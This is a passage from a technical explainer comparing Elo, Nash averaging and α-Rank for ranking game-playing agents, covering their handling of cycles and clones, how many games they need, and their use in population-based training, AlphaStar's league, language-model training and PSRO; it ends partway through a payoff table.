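The scores for Rock, its clone, Paper and Scissors can be worked out by hand. Suppose α is large, so that a winning mutant always takes over and a losing one never does. Write r, c, p and s for the shares of time that the crowd spends on Rock, the clone, Paper and Scissors. Over a long period, the crowd must leave each agent as often as it arrives, which gives four equations. (The chance of 1/3 that a particular mutant appears is the same in every term, so it cancels out.)

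- Rock: r(1 + 1/m) = s + c/m
- Clone: c(1 + 1/m) = s + r/m
- Paper: p = r + c
- Scissors: 2s = p

For example, the crowd leaves Rock when Paper invades or when the clone takes over by luck, and it arrives from Scissors or from the clone. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives r = c, and substituting this into the first gives r = s. Paper's equation gives p = 2r. The shares add to 1, so 5r = 1. Rock, the clone and Scissors each score 0.2, and Paper scores 0.4.

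Without the clone of Rock, each agent beats one other and loses to one other, so each has an α-Rank score of 1/3. Adding the clone raises Paper's score because the population can now switch to Paper from two agents instead of one. It lowers Scissors' score because either of two mutants can now displace Scissors. With k copies of Rock, Paper scores k/(2k + 1), while Scissors and each copy score 1/(2k + 1). With ten copies, Paper scores about 0.48 and Scissors less than 0.05.

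| | Elo rating | Nash weight | Nash rating | α-Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Clone of Rock** | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Paper** | +92 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Scissors** | −92 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.2 |

α-Rank can handle a cycle, but adding a copy of an agent can still distort the ranking. α-Rank puts the same agent first as Elo does, for much the same reason. Omidshafiei and colleagues named sensitivity to copies as one of Elo's two key limitations, but their own method has the same limitation whenever the copied agent belongs to a cycle at the top.

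The damage is more limited than with Elo, though. All four agents remain in the sink component, so a developer who only wants to know which agents survive gets the right answer with or without the clone. Copies of an agent outside the sink component do not change the large-α scores, because the population abandons that agent and never returns. A company therefore could not raise any agent's score by adding copies of a hopeless program.

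### What α-Rank found in 2019

Omidshafiei and colleagues compared seven versions of AlphaGo with different combinations of a value network, a policy network and rollouts (fast simulated games). The version with all three scored 1.0 and the others scored zero. There were no cycles among the seven, but the cycle described earlier also involved Zen, which was not in this comparison.

The 56 saved versions of AlphaZero were harder to separate. The final version had the top score, but it was only 0.39. Five earlier versions shared nearly all the rest, with scores of 0.22, 0.19, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.01, so the final version must have lost to or tied with at least one of its predecessors. When the ranking was repeated for each stage of training, α-Rank and the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium gave different weights, but both gave almost all of the weight to recent versions. Some older versions dropped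 out and later came back, occasionally more than once.

Cycles were common among ten agents that played simulated two-a-side football. Six of the ten survived under α-Rank, with scores from 0.42 down to 0.04. The top three were the agents that the original football study had identified as strongest, and the other three were not ones it had singled out.

The poker experiments used games that Nash averaging can't handle. In Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, three or four players each had a choice of four agents from successive rounds of training. α-Rank scored all 64 combinations for three players and all 256 for four. With three players, the best combination (0.22) used a final-round agent in two seats and an agent from the round before in the other. Using final-round agents in every seat came second (0.14). With four players it came fifth, and no combination scored above 0.08. These results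 are hard to turn into a list of the best agents, because an agent's value depends on its seat and on the other agents in the game.

In Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game, each of two players had three agents from the first three rounds of PSRO. All the weight went to the combination in which both players used their earliest agent, meaning that neither player gained by switching to a later one.

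These experiments show that α-Rank runs on real data and gives plausible results, but they provide no independent standard for judging whether its order is better than another method's. The football comparison comes closest to providing one. It supports the top three but does not settle whether the other three survivors deserve their places.

### Where the two methods differ

Outside two-player zero-sum games, α-Rank still gives a single answer, but choosing the Nash equilibrium with the most entropy no longer works well. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) shows this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each swerves or goes straight. The paper's version has three equilibria. In one, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. In the other two, one driver swerves and the other goes straight.

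Maximum entropy selects the random equilibrium, in which the two actions have equal ratings. If "straight" is duplicated, a driver who goes straight can toss a coin between the two copies, which adds one bit of entropy to an equilibrium that had none. The random equilibrium has only 0.99 bits, so maximum entropy no longer selects it. Going straight now rates one point above swerving for the driver who does it, and the rule doesn't determine which driver that should be. Nash averaging's immunity to copies is therefore specific to two-player zero-sum games. The same paper proposes ratings that ignore copies in other games too.

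The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. Nash equilibria are easy to compute in two-player zero-sum games but probably not in others. α-Rank's running time grows with the cube of the number of combinations in any game, so twice as many combinations take up to eight times as long.

Ties are easy to misread in either method. Under Nash averaging, all agents with a positive weight in the equilibrium must have the same rating, since otherwise a player would shift weight towards the better ones. A tie doesn't show how two agents do against each other or how much weight each has. In Omidshafiei and colleagues' example of rock-paper-scissors with uneven stakes, all three agents tie even though their equilibrium weights are 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16.

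Balduzzi and colleagues found a more surprising tie when they applied Nash averaging to published scores on 54 Atari games. One player in their meta-game chose among 20 contestants, including a human, and the other chose games that the contestants would find hard. The human tied for first place with the best programs, which means that the human matched them on some mixture of the games. The researchers concluded that programs had looked superhuman on average because the collection favoured games that suited them. They also warned that the result depends on which agents and games are in the data. For example, the method can't detect that a game tests a skill if no contestant has that skill.

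Under α-Rank, agents tie when the population spends equal time on them. In rock-paper-scissors with uneven stakes, each agent scores 1/3 at large α because the cycle of who beats whom is unchanged. At moderate α, the size of each win matters and Paper comes out ahead. But the most common tie is at zero. The six losing AlphaGo versions all share second place, though some were far stronger than others. When there is a clear winner, an α-Rank leaderboard would identify it but leave the rest tied, whereas Elo would put them in order.

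### How many games a ranking needs

In practice, developers estimate win probabilities from a limited number of games, and both methods can amplify the errors in these estimates. In the example with A, B and C, suppose developers know only that C wins between 49% and 51% of its games against A. A's α-Rank score could then be 1/3 or 1, depending on whether C's true win rate is above or below 50%.

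Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how many games would be enough. For an infinite α, every arrow in the response graph has to point the right way. This is guaranteed with probability at least 1 − δ if each combination of agents plays more than

8M² × ln(2SK / δ) / Δ²

games. Here S is the number of combinations, K is the number of players and M is the largest possible payoff, positive or negative. Δ is the smallest difference that any player's switch of agent makes to that player's average payoff.

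Ten agents in a two-player game make 100 combinations. If a win counts as +½ and a loss as −½, 95% confidence requires about 1,800 games per combination when the smallest gap is ten percentage points, and about 180,000 when it is one point. Adding agents or demanding more confidence has much less effect on the games needed per combination, because that number grows only logarithmically with either.

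The formula doesn't help when two payoffs are exactly equal. Rowland and colleagues excluded such cases because no procedure that keeps playing until it reaches a set confidence level can be guaranteed to stop. Clones have equal payoffs against every opponent, so they break the guarantee as well as changing the scores. Near-copies are almost as bad because they make Δ tiny, and a population of saved versions of one program contains many of them.

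For a finite α, the proven guarantee is far too conservative to use. With a crowd of 50, α = 1 and payoffs between −1 and 1, it requires more than 10⁸⁵ games per combination. Rowland and colleagues simulated noisy games from the football payoffs and a three-player poker table, treating both as exact, and compared the resulting rankings with the correct ones. In these simulations, reasonably accurate scores took only on the order of 1,000 games per combination, though higher values of α took more. At 1,000 games per pairing, the AlphaZero table, which has 1,540 pairings, would need about 1.5 million games.

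Many of those games would be wasted on results that were already clear. Rowland and colleagues therefore proposed ResponseGraphUCB, which plays games only where the direction of an arrow is in doubt. It keeps a margin of error around each payoff and treats an arrow as settled once the margins of the two payoffs being compared no longer overlap. Versions with looser margins needed roughly a tenth as many games as the others and still made few mistakes.

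Requiring very high confidence in each comparison led some versions of the procedure to get more arrows wrong overall. The football table involves 900 comparisons, the budget was capped at 100,000 games, and these versions used most of the budget on a handful of close comparisons. Accepting a higher risk of error on each arrow spread the games more widely and reduced the total number of errors. In poker, the rankings varied more from run to run, probably because more of the payoff gaps were close to zero.

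Some uncertainty about the payoffs will always remain, so Rowland and colleagues also worked out how to convert the payoffs' margins of error into ranges for the scores. For each agent, their method searches the response graphs that fit the data for those in which the population spends the most and the least time on that agent. A developer about to copy one agent and delete another can then check whether their ranges overlap.

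A ranking doesn't require settling the direction of every arrow. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) illustrated this with two good agents and two bad ones. The good agents always beat the bad ones, one good agent beats the other 55% of the time, and the bad agents are evenly matched. The better good agent scores 1 regardless of how the bad ones do against each other, but ResponseGraphUCB used much of its sampling budget trying to determine which bad agent was better.

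Rashid and colleagues instead chose the games expected to reduce uncertainty about the α-Rank scores the most. Their program keeps a range of plausible payoff tables, calculates the scores for each, and simulates possible results for every pairing to pick the next game. In a test with two good agents and two bad ones, it concentrated on the match between the good agents but was hardly better than ResponseGraphUCB. It was clearly better with three good agents in a cycle and five bad ones. The gain grew when the researchers specified that the two win rates in a pairing add up to 100%, and which groups of pairings had equal win rates.

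This method requires more computation between games. Choosing a single pairing among four agents took 80,000 α-Rank calculations. That makes sense if games take a long time, and Rashid and colleagues cited about 40 minutes for a game of chess and up to two hours for the video game *Dota 2*. But they tested the method only on small invented tables, where the calculations are quick. They also tried a rule that needs less computation, based on which results would shift the scores furthest, and it did about as well.

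### When the table itself is too large

Choosing games carefully helps only if the payoff table is small enough to work with. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019), in *αα-Rank*, disputed the claim that α-Rank is tractable for games with many players. With N players and k agents each, the payoff table covers k^N combinations. α-Rank's running time is modest relative to that number, but the number grows exponentially with N. They compared the claim to saying that the travelling salesman problem is easy because the shortest route can be picked quickly once every possible route has been listed.

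Omidshafiei and colleagues replied, according to the same paper, that the method takes the full payoff table as its input. With the input defined this way, their claim is correct, but evaluators still have to fill in the table. Yang and colleagues also conjectured that finding the top-ranked combination is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient method is unlikely to exist. They gave an informal argument but no proof.

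They also estimated the cost in dollars, less convincingly. For 20 players with eight agents each, they estimated that building the Markov chain alone would cost about a trillion dollars, but the formula and hardware prices in their paper give about $72,000. Their estimate of $207 million for a table of seven Go programs appears to include the computing used to train the programs, which a developer who already has them wouldn't pay for again. Their objection still holds despite these errors, because 20 players with eight agents each have about 10¹⁸ combinations, and playing each once, at one game per second, would take more than 30 billion years.

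The alternative, αα-Rank, estimates the scores without storing the whole chain. It picks combinations at random and adjusts the scores a little each time. An extended version starts with a few agents per player and adds the best responses to the current top combination, much as PSRO does. On random tables with 10,000 rows, αα-Rank was about 1,000 times faster than the standard program. In a simulation of five cars with five driving styles each, it correctly ranked the combination of five sensible drivers first. The extended version also handled a physics model with 25 players and two choices each (about 33 million combinations) on one desktop-sized machine.

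In the physics model, a formula supplies every payoff instantly. Rashid and colleagues pointed out that αα-Rank assumes that payoffs are quick to compute and free of noise, which is rarely true when each payoff is an average over long games. The worst-case computing time is no better than before. Yang and colleagues did not prove that the extended version always finds the right answer.

The objection becomes more serious as the number of players grows. A hundred agents that meet two at a time form 4,950 pairings, and both Nash averaging and α-Rank can easily process a table of that size. The earlier example, with ten agents for each of five players, would need 100 million games at 1,000 per combination. α-Rank has the least competition from Nash averaging in games with many players, but its table is also hardest to fill for those games.

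## What happens when population-based training selects agents by rating?

In population-based training (PBT), a program acts on the ranking without a person interpreting it first, so the program can remove an agent that the ratings undervalue before anyone notices what that agent was good at.

### The training loop

An agent's neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers also have to choose settings that the network doesn't learn, such as how large each adjustment should be. PBT searches for good settings while the agents train. Each agent repeatedly goes through four steps:

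1. It trains for a while with its current settings.
2. The program measures its performance.
3. If it is doing worse than another agent, it copies that agent's weights and settings.
4. The program slightly alters the copied settings, and training resumes.

Jaderberg and colleagues tried several rules for the third step when they introduced the method in 2017. Under one, an agent compared its last ten scores with those of a randomly chosen agent and copied that agent if a statistical test showed it was better. Under another, the program ranked the whole population, and each agent in the bottom 20% copied a random agent from the top 20%. The program usually altered a setting by multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2.

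With 40 agents learning tasks in a 3D environment, the best agent trained by population-based training (PBT) averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search over settings with the same number of agents. Copying weights and altering settings both contributed. But PBT is greedy, meaning it favours whichever agents are currently ahead. Populations of ten or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes worse results because they held too few alternatives, while 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains.

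In those experiments, an agent's score didn't depend on who else was in the population, so deleting a weak agent didn't change the others' scores. When agents are rated by playing each other, deleting one also removes an opponent used to rate the others.

In Capture the Flag, the training program regularly compared each of the 30 agents with another one and used their Elo ratings to estimate how often two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. If the difference was large enough, the weaker agent copied the other's network, internal reward and settings. Jaderberg and colleagues give the threshold as a win probability of 70%, presumably meaning that the stronger team needed at least a 70% chance of winning. Because a team's rating was the sum of its members' ratings, a lead of about 74 points per agent was enough. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down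 by 20%, and the agent had 1,000 games to learn before it could change again.

The researchers listed two limitations of the selection step. It was greedy, and it was hard to keep the population diverse.

### How selection can lose a strategy

A training program might delete the lowest-rated agent and copy the highest-rated one every round. In the earlier population of two Rocks, one Paper and one Scissors, it would first replace Scissors with a second Paper. The table shows what happens over repeated rounds.

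| | population | highest rated | lowest rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Rock, Rock, Paper, Scissors | Paper | Scissors |
| **After round 1** | Rock, Rock, Paper, Paper | Paper | Rock |
| **After round 2** | Rock, Paper, Paper, Paper | Paper | Rock |
| **After round 3** | Paper, Paper, Paper, Paper | all tied | all tied |

Scissors would win every game against the final population, but the ratings did not reveal this problem because paper ranked first throughout.

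Comparing agents two at a time, as in Capture the Flag, can cause the same mistake. The original ratings predict that Paper beats Scissors 74% of the time, so with a 70% threshold for individual agents, Scissors would copy Paper, an agent it always beats.

Real agents keep learning between rounds, so the outcome is less final. In a population of Papers, an agent rewarded for winning should eventually learn to play Scissors. It would then have the top rating and its copies would spread, which would allow Rock to return. The news site Inverse quoted DeepMind describing such an agent as "chasing its tail". *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of circling under several training schemes in which an agent plays only itself and its earlier versions. A *StarCraft* strategy that took weeks to develop is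 harder to relearn than Rock.

Still, a selection rule has to drop some strategies. In Capture the Flag, agents began following their teammates around midway through training and later mostly stopped. According to DeepMind, they had by then learned to cooperate in more complementary ways. The program has to distinguish an obsolete strategy from one that is losing only because of which other agents are in the population.

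### Would a better ranking prevent this?

The simplest fix is to use match results instead of ratings, which means picking two agents at random, letting them play, and having the loser copy the winner. Scissors would then never copy Paper. But copying can't bring back a strategy once its last copy is gone, and a population of four soon loses two of its three strategies. A population that starts with two Rocks, one Paper and one Scissors ends up all Paper 51% of the time, all Rock 28% and all Scissors 21%. The cloned Rock still gives Paper an advantage, though a smaller one than under Elo.

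**Nash averaging** rates all four agents equally, so a program that copies only agents with a clear lead will copy none of them. All three strategies survive, but selection stops. If the program breaks ties at random, chance will eventually fill the population with copies of a single agent.

Nash averaging can still identify an agent that loses to all the others. If one is added as a fifth agent, its rating is −1 while the other four stay at zero. The program can safely delete it, but the ratings give no basis for choosing which of the other four should replace it. Nash ratings can also change sharply when the results barely change, so a PBT program could delete an agent because of a difference in results that would take hundreds of thousands of games to confirm.

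**α-Rank.** Paper comes first with a score of 0.4, and the other three tie on 0.2. Suppose the program copies Paper and deletes one of the three at random. If it deletes Scissors, which has a one-in-three chance, Paper takes over. If it deletes a Rock, the population has two Papers, so Scissors comes first, and Rock, the only agent that beats Scissors, could be deleted in the next round. It takes three rounds on average for the program to delete the only agent that beats the leader.

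The program could instead keep every agent in the sink component, which here means all four. Like Nash averaging's tie, this identifies which agents to keep but not which to copy.

A less obvious fix is to select agents by their weight in the Nash equilibrium instead of their rating. The two Rocks have weights of 1/6 each, and Paper and Scissors have 1/3 each. Selection therefore deletes a Rock and copies Paper or Scissors, which keeps all three strategies. Later rounds also keep all three, because the agents that share a strategy always have the lowest weights.

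This depends on the stakes being even. In the earlier version with uneven stakes, the three agents had weights of 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. If the agent with weight 5/8 is cloned, each copy gets 5/16, and the program deletes the agent with weight 1/16. That agent has no duplicate, so deleting it breaks the cycle again.

These repairs all fail because whether an agent is worth keeping depends on which others remain. Deleting one of the two Rocks does no harm while the other is still there, but deleting Scissors leaves Paper unbeaten. Even a score that measured this would need recalculating after every deletion, because each Rock is expendable only until the other is deleted. A ranking that handles cycles can therefore help a program discard agents that are weak against every opponent worth playing, but reducing it to one fitness number per agent doesn't determine which member of a cycle to copy.

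This conclusion comes from reasoning about an invented population, not from an experiment. The PBT systems for Capture the Flag and simulated football selected agents by Elo, and AlphaStar relied on a league of opponents. The language-model systems of 2026 used Elo or average results. None of these systems used Nash averaging or α-Rank to decide which agents to copy.

### Elo for training, Nash averaging for testing

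The football study came close to such an experiment because it used both kinds of rating, though for different purposes. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents to play two-a-side football in a physics simulator. Each match ended with the first goal or after 45 seconds. The program drew the four players at random from the population and used ratings only to decide which agents to replace.

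When an agent had trained for long enough, the program compared its Elo rating with that of a randomly chosen agent. If the first agent's expected win rate against the other was below 47%, it copied the other agent's network. Each of its settings had a 50% chance of being replaced with the other agent's value, and then a 10% chance of being randomly altered.

An expected win rate of 47% corresponds to a gap of 21 Elo points. Liu and colleagues used an update step of 0.1, instead of the usual 16 or 32, to stop lucky results from causing replacements. At that rate, opening a 21-point gap takes about 200 results in the same agent's favor. The smaller step reduces errors caused by chance, but not those caused by cycles.

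Selection helped a lot, and the agents improved quickly once copying began after two billion training steps. They received small rewards for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal. As training went on, selection reduced the importance of the reward for running towards the ball, and the agents gradually stopped crowding around it and began making long passes.

To choose test opponents for measuring this progress, the researchers took ten teams from earlier training runs, ran a million matches between them and applied Nash averaging. Only three teams, A, B and C, had any weight in the equilibrium. A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Because these figures include draws, they don't prove that the three teams form a cycle. But three agents can share a Nash equilibrium of this kind only if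 they form a cycle or are all exactly level.

Under Elo, however, B came first of the ten teams with 1084 points, C had 1069, and A was fifth with 1016. These ratings imply that B should beat A about 60% of the time (the paper gives 62%), although A has the better record in their matches. If the teams had been in the training population, A's expected win rate of 40% would have been well below the threshold, and the program would have replaced A with a copy of B.

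The two methods also gave different results for the finished agents. The researchers held a tournament between the best teams from five training runs, each with a different design. The design with the highest Elo rating did worse than another against the three test teams. The researchers concluded that the training population was less diverse than the test teams, and suggested making diversity part of training. Nash averaging had revealed a weakness that selection by Elo had left in place, but they didn't test whether selecting by Nash averaging would have removed it.

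### AlphaStar kept its old opponents

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the AlphaStar paper, describes the game as having "a vast space of cyclic, non-transitive strategies and counter-strategies". The AlphaStar team expected cycles from the start, and changed what happened to agents after training instead of looking for a rating that could handle them.

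As AlphaStar's agents trained, they occasionally added frozen copies of themselves to a league. A frozen copy learned nothing more, but later agents still had to play it. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three kinds of agent:

- Main agents trained against themselves and all the frozen copies. They had to become good against everyone.
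- Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters trained against all the frozen copies, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

When an exploiter added a frozen copy of itself to the league, the program could reset the exploiter to an early version that had learned only from human games. The exploiter then had to look for a new weakness, while the frozen copy continued to exploit the old one. Main agents played most often against the opponents that beat them most.

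An exploiter that beats the main agents but loses to everyone else would have a poor Elo rating. Scissors is such an agent in the four-agent population. A PBT program would delete it, but a league would keep a frozen copy, and Paper would keep losing to that copy until Paper learned to counter it. DeepMind (2019) described this as the main idea behind the league, comparing exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

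When PBT overwrites an agent, the agent stops both learning and being an opponent. The league also separates these two decisions, so an agent can stop learning and remain an opponent indefinitely. Hernandez and colleagues treat the decisions as separate parts of any self-play scheme, with one rule for which past versions to keep and another for how often to play them. They cite a program for *Dota 2* that played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions, favouring those from which it still had most to learn.

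AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but that doesn't show how much its league contributed. A smaller copy of the league by the Chinese company Tencent gives some idea of its limits. AlphaStar's league had 12 learning agents, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three races. Tencent's league, described in *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters for a single race, and it processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. The agents kept getting stronger, but in several attempts the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the rest of the league also used only a few kinds of unit.

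A league can preserve strategies, but its agents have to discover them first. To help with this, Han and colleagues started some exploiters from different styles of human play, such as games with a particular unit. They also let some past exploiters resume training and taught the main agent the basics of which units counter which. After 57 days, the final agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. Because the researchers made several changes together, the win record doesn't show which change mattered most.

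### Elo in language-model training

By 2026, researchers were using Elo to guide the training of language models, but usually not to decide which models to delete. In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) used it to choose opponents for Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained against three fixed models. For each prompt, another model judged whether Qwen2.5-7B's answer was better than the opponent's, and the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

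The trained model started with a rating of 1350. The opponents had 1400, 1700 and 2000, which the researchers had assigned from the models' sizes and estimated abilities. The probability of choosing an opponent was proportional to

e^(−|rating gap| / T)

where T controls how strongly the program prefers opponents of similar strength. With T at 200, one of the values they tried, the model would begin with 79% of its comparisons against the weakest opponent, 18% against the middle one and 4% against the strongest. With T at 20 it would face almost only the weakest, and with T at 2,000 it would face all three about equally often. As its rating rose, it would meet the stronger ones more often.

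The results after 500 training steps were mixed. The table includes AlpacaEval, with and without its correction for long answers, and MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations.

| training method | AlpacaEval | corrected for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
| **Scores for single answers** | 49.0% | 37.4% | 7.79 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B as only opponent** | 48.2% | 35.8% | 7.99 |
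| **Qwen2.5-32B as only opponent** | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.89 |
| **Qwen3-8B as only opponent** | 46.5% | 34.3% | 7.86 |
| **Opponents chosen by Elo** | 51.2% | 38.0% | 7.82 |

Choosing opponents by Elo matched the best single opponent on AlpacaEval and beat it by 2.5 points after the length correction. But it was only 0.6 points ahead of a method with no opponents, and on MT-Bench it ended slightly below the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues attributed the MT-Bench result to the decline of Qwen3-8B, by then the main opponent. But Qwen3-8B could not have declined, because it was fixed and its answers had been stored in advance. The scores they cite belong to the model trained against it. More likely, long training against Qwen3-8B hurts performance on MT-Bench.

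A cycle of wins among agents would do less damage when ratings only set how often a model practises against each opponent than it would in population-based training. If an opponent's rating were wrong, the model would practise against it too much or too little, but the opponent would still be available later.

### Elo in the evolution of prompts and programs

Some systems improve an agent by rewriting its prompt or program while leaving the underlying language model unchanged. Elo's role in these systems is closer to its role in PBT. Each round, a language model writes a new version of the agent from an existing one, called the parent, and the system decides whether to keep the new version and which version to develop next.

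Systems that evolve agents normally score every version on examples with known answers. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such scores. In their Soft Elo method, a language model compares a new version's answers with those of its parent and three random earlier versions, on three examples each. The method uses these 12 verdicts to update the ratings, and versions with higher ratings are more likely to become parents.

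The paper's main result is that the best of six new methods equalled or beat the standard one in all 20 combinations of model and task, but the best of six will often win by luck. Soft Elo on its own did about as well as the standard method. Across the 12 combinations that used Qwen models, it did better in six, worse in five and tied in one, and its average accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 70.3% for the standard method.

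A fairer test of Elo selection compares Soft Elo with Direct, which uses the same kind of AI verdicts to accept new versions but chooses parents by their measured scores. Direct averaged 71.4% and beat Soft Elo in seven of the 12 combinations. Choosing parents by Elo therefore lowered accuracy slightly on average, but it required no scored examples during evolution. Soft Elo fell furthest behind on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, where the smallest model scored 59.3% with Soft Elo and 77.2% with Direct.

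### Does Elo accommodate cycles?

Borthwick and Ash (2026) make a stronger claim for Elo in *RoboPhD*. Their system evolves agents that turn plain-English questions into database queries. Each agent combines a set of instructions for a language model with a program that analyses a database. In each round, three agents answer the same 150 questions from five randomly chosen databases. The system compares their accuracies in pairs and updates their Elo ratings with a step size (K) of 32.

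The next round includes the winner, a newly written agent, and one picked at random from the two other agents with the highest Elo ratings, so only one of the three places depends on Elo. After 18 rounds, the system had expanded the starting agent from 70 lines to about 1,500. Accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 57.2% to 66.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest of the three models tested, and from 69.0% to 71.3% with Claude Opus 4.5, the most expensive.

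Borthwick and Ash argue that Elo "naturally accommodates rock-paper-scissors dynamics", in which A beats B on one sample of questions, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third. This cycle comes from changing the questions between rounds. Within a round, agents are compared by their accuracy on the same questions, so if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

Elo doesn't capture such a cycle either. The three agents end up with almost equal ratings, as in rock-paper-scissors, and because the ratings are updated after every game, the most recent winner can hold a narrow lead. The ratings don't show which agent beat which, so they can't be used to choose the right agent for a particular kind of database.

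Elo lets new agents join at any time, and a round with hard questions doesn't lower everyone's rating, which matters because accuracy often ranges from 60% to 80% between samples. But it treats a lead of one question in 150 the same as a lead of 30. If the aim is the highest accuracy over all 6,600 training questions, each agent's average on a large common sample would measure this more directly, and averages can't form a cycle. The main results compare the evolved agents only with the starting one, so they don't show whether Elo selected better agents than average accuracy would have.

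The way RoboPhD produces new agents may matter more for diversity than its ratings do. Its best agent came from three parents that had all reached 76% accuracy in the previous round using different approaches. Population-based training would have had to copy one of them, but the language model wrote a new agent that combined all three.

### Telling selection from improvement

Combining agents helps only if the new agent inherits something useful. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) tested this in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, using language-model agents that negotiated over three items and differed only in their prompts. Each round, the system scored agents against others in the population, tended to remove the lowest scorers, and created new prompts by merging existing ones.

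Scores from within a population can't show whether its members are improving, because their opponents may be improving too. Elo has the same problem because each game adds as many points to one player's rating as it takes from the other's, so the average rating of a fixed group never changes. Chong and colleagues therefore measured progress against a separate, unchanging panel of opponents.

The population's average score against this panel can rise even if training produces no agent better than the best starting one. If the starting agents score 30, 50 and 70, the average is 50, and replacing the first two with copies of the third raises it to 70. The researchers counted a run as successful only if the final average exceeded the score of the best starting agent.

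The result depended on how the system merged prompts. When a language model rewrote the whole prompt, the new agent moved only about a third of the requested distance towards the better agent's behaviour, and no run passed the test. When the system kept the original prompt and added short rules or sample replies from the better agent, every run passed. Both methods used the same selection rule, so a population can repeatedly select by results and still produce nothing better than its best starting agent.

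## Can α-Rank choose the opponents that new agents train against?

Population-based training loses strategies because it deletes agents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep every agent, so there is no need to choose which member of a cycle to copy. The ranking only sets how often a new agent plays against each old one. α-Rank can fail at this, although it seems well suited because it gives some weight to every member of a cycle at the top. Muller and colleagues found a game with only five strategies in which training against α-Rank's weights never finds the best one.

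### The PSRO loop

Lanctot and colleagues start with one agent per player, which acts at random. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It plays the matches that are still missing from the payoff table.
2. A rule called the meta-solver turns the table into weights over the agents.
3. For each player, the program trains a new agent against the weighted mixture of the other players' agents and adds it to the population.

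The old agents don't learn during the third step, so they are a fixed part of the new agent's environment, and any single-agent reinforcement-learning method can train it. The loop ends when training no longer produces an agent that gains anything against the mixture, or when the computing budget runs out.

The first step takes a lot of work when there are many players. In a five-player game, increasing the number of agents per player from ten to eleven adds 61,051 entries to the table.

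Lanctot and colleagues wanted to stop agents from adapting too closely to their training partners. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag, repeated the training several times from different random starts, then paired agents from different runs. On three maps, the pairs' combined reward fell by 34%, 63% and 72%, even though every run used the same method. With a parallel version of PSRO, the drops were only 6%, 8% and 15%. In two other games, which needed little coordination, agents trained in the ordinary way lost almost nothing when they changed partners.

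### Fictitious play and double oracle

Several older methods are special cases of this loop with different weights. If all the weight is on the newest opponent, each agent learns only to beat the one before it, so in rock-paper-scissors the agents cycle forever. Equal weights on all the agents give fictitious play, a method from 1951. Nash equilibrium weights give double oracle, which *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces to 2003 research on planning against an adversary.

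If the population starts with Rock, the first new agent is Paper under either rule. Double oracle then puts all its weight on Paper, because Paper beats Rock, so the next agent is Scissors. The equilibrium of all three gives each a weight of 1/3. No agent can beat that mixture on average, so the loop stops.

Fictitious play is slower. Against half Rock and half Paper, Paper earns 0.5 and Scissors earns 0, so the second new agent is another Paper. Against two Papers and one Rock, Paper and Scissors both earn 1/3, so the third may be Paper again. These copies are useful, though, because they are the only way to shift the weights. Fictitious play approaches an equilibrium by repeatedly adding the same few strategies in the right proportions.

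Fictitious play always converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but not in all other games. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, ran it on a variant of rock-paper-scissors that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964. At equilibrium, each player chooses each strategy with probability 1/3. After 100,000 rounds, the first player's frequencies were 31%, 60% and 9%, because play cycled through the strategies and the cycles kept getting longer.

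Double oracle is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of the whole game if the game is finite. At an equilibrium of the current population, no existing agent gains against the mixture, so any agent that does gain must be new. A finite game has a limited number of strategies, so the loop eventually stops. The mixture is then an equilibrium because no strategy in the whole game gains against it.

The guarantee does not cover speed. The loop may have to add every strategy first, as in rock-paper-scissors. Bighashdel and colleagues note that the mixture can also become easier to exploit along the way. Outside two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium in the second step may be too hard to compute, which is why Muller and colleagues turned to α-Rank.

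### A game in which α-Rank misses the best strategy

The paper's counterexample is a zero-sum game with strategies A, B, C, D and X. The paper uses φ for the large stake and ε for the small one, which are set to 10 and 0.1 here. Each entry is the payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | against X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
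| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
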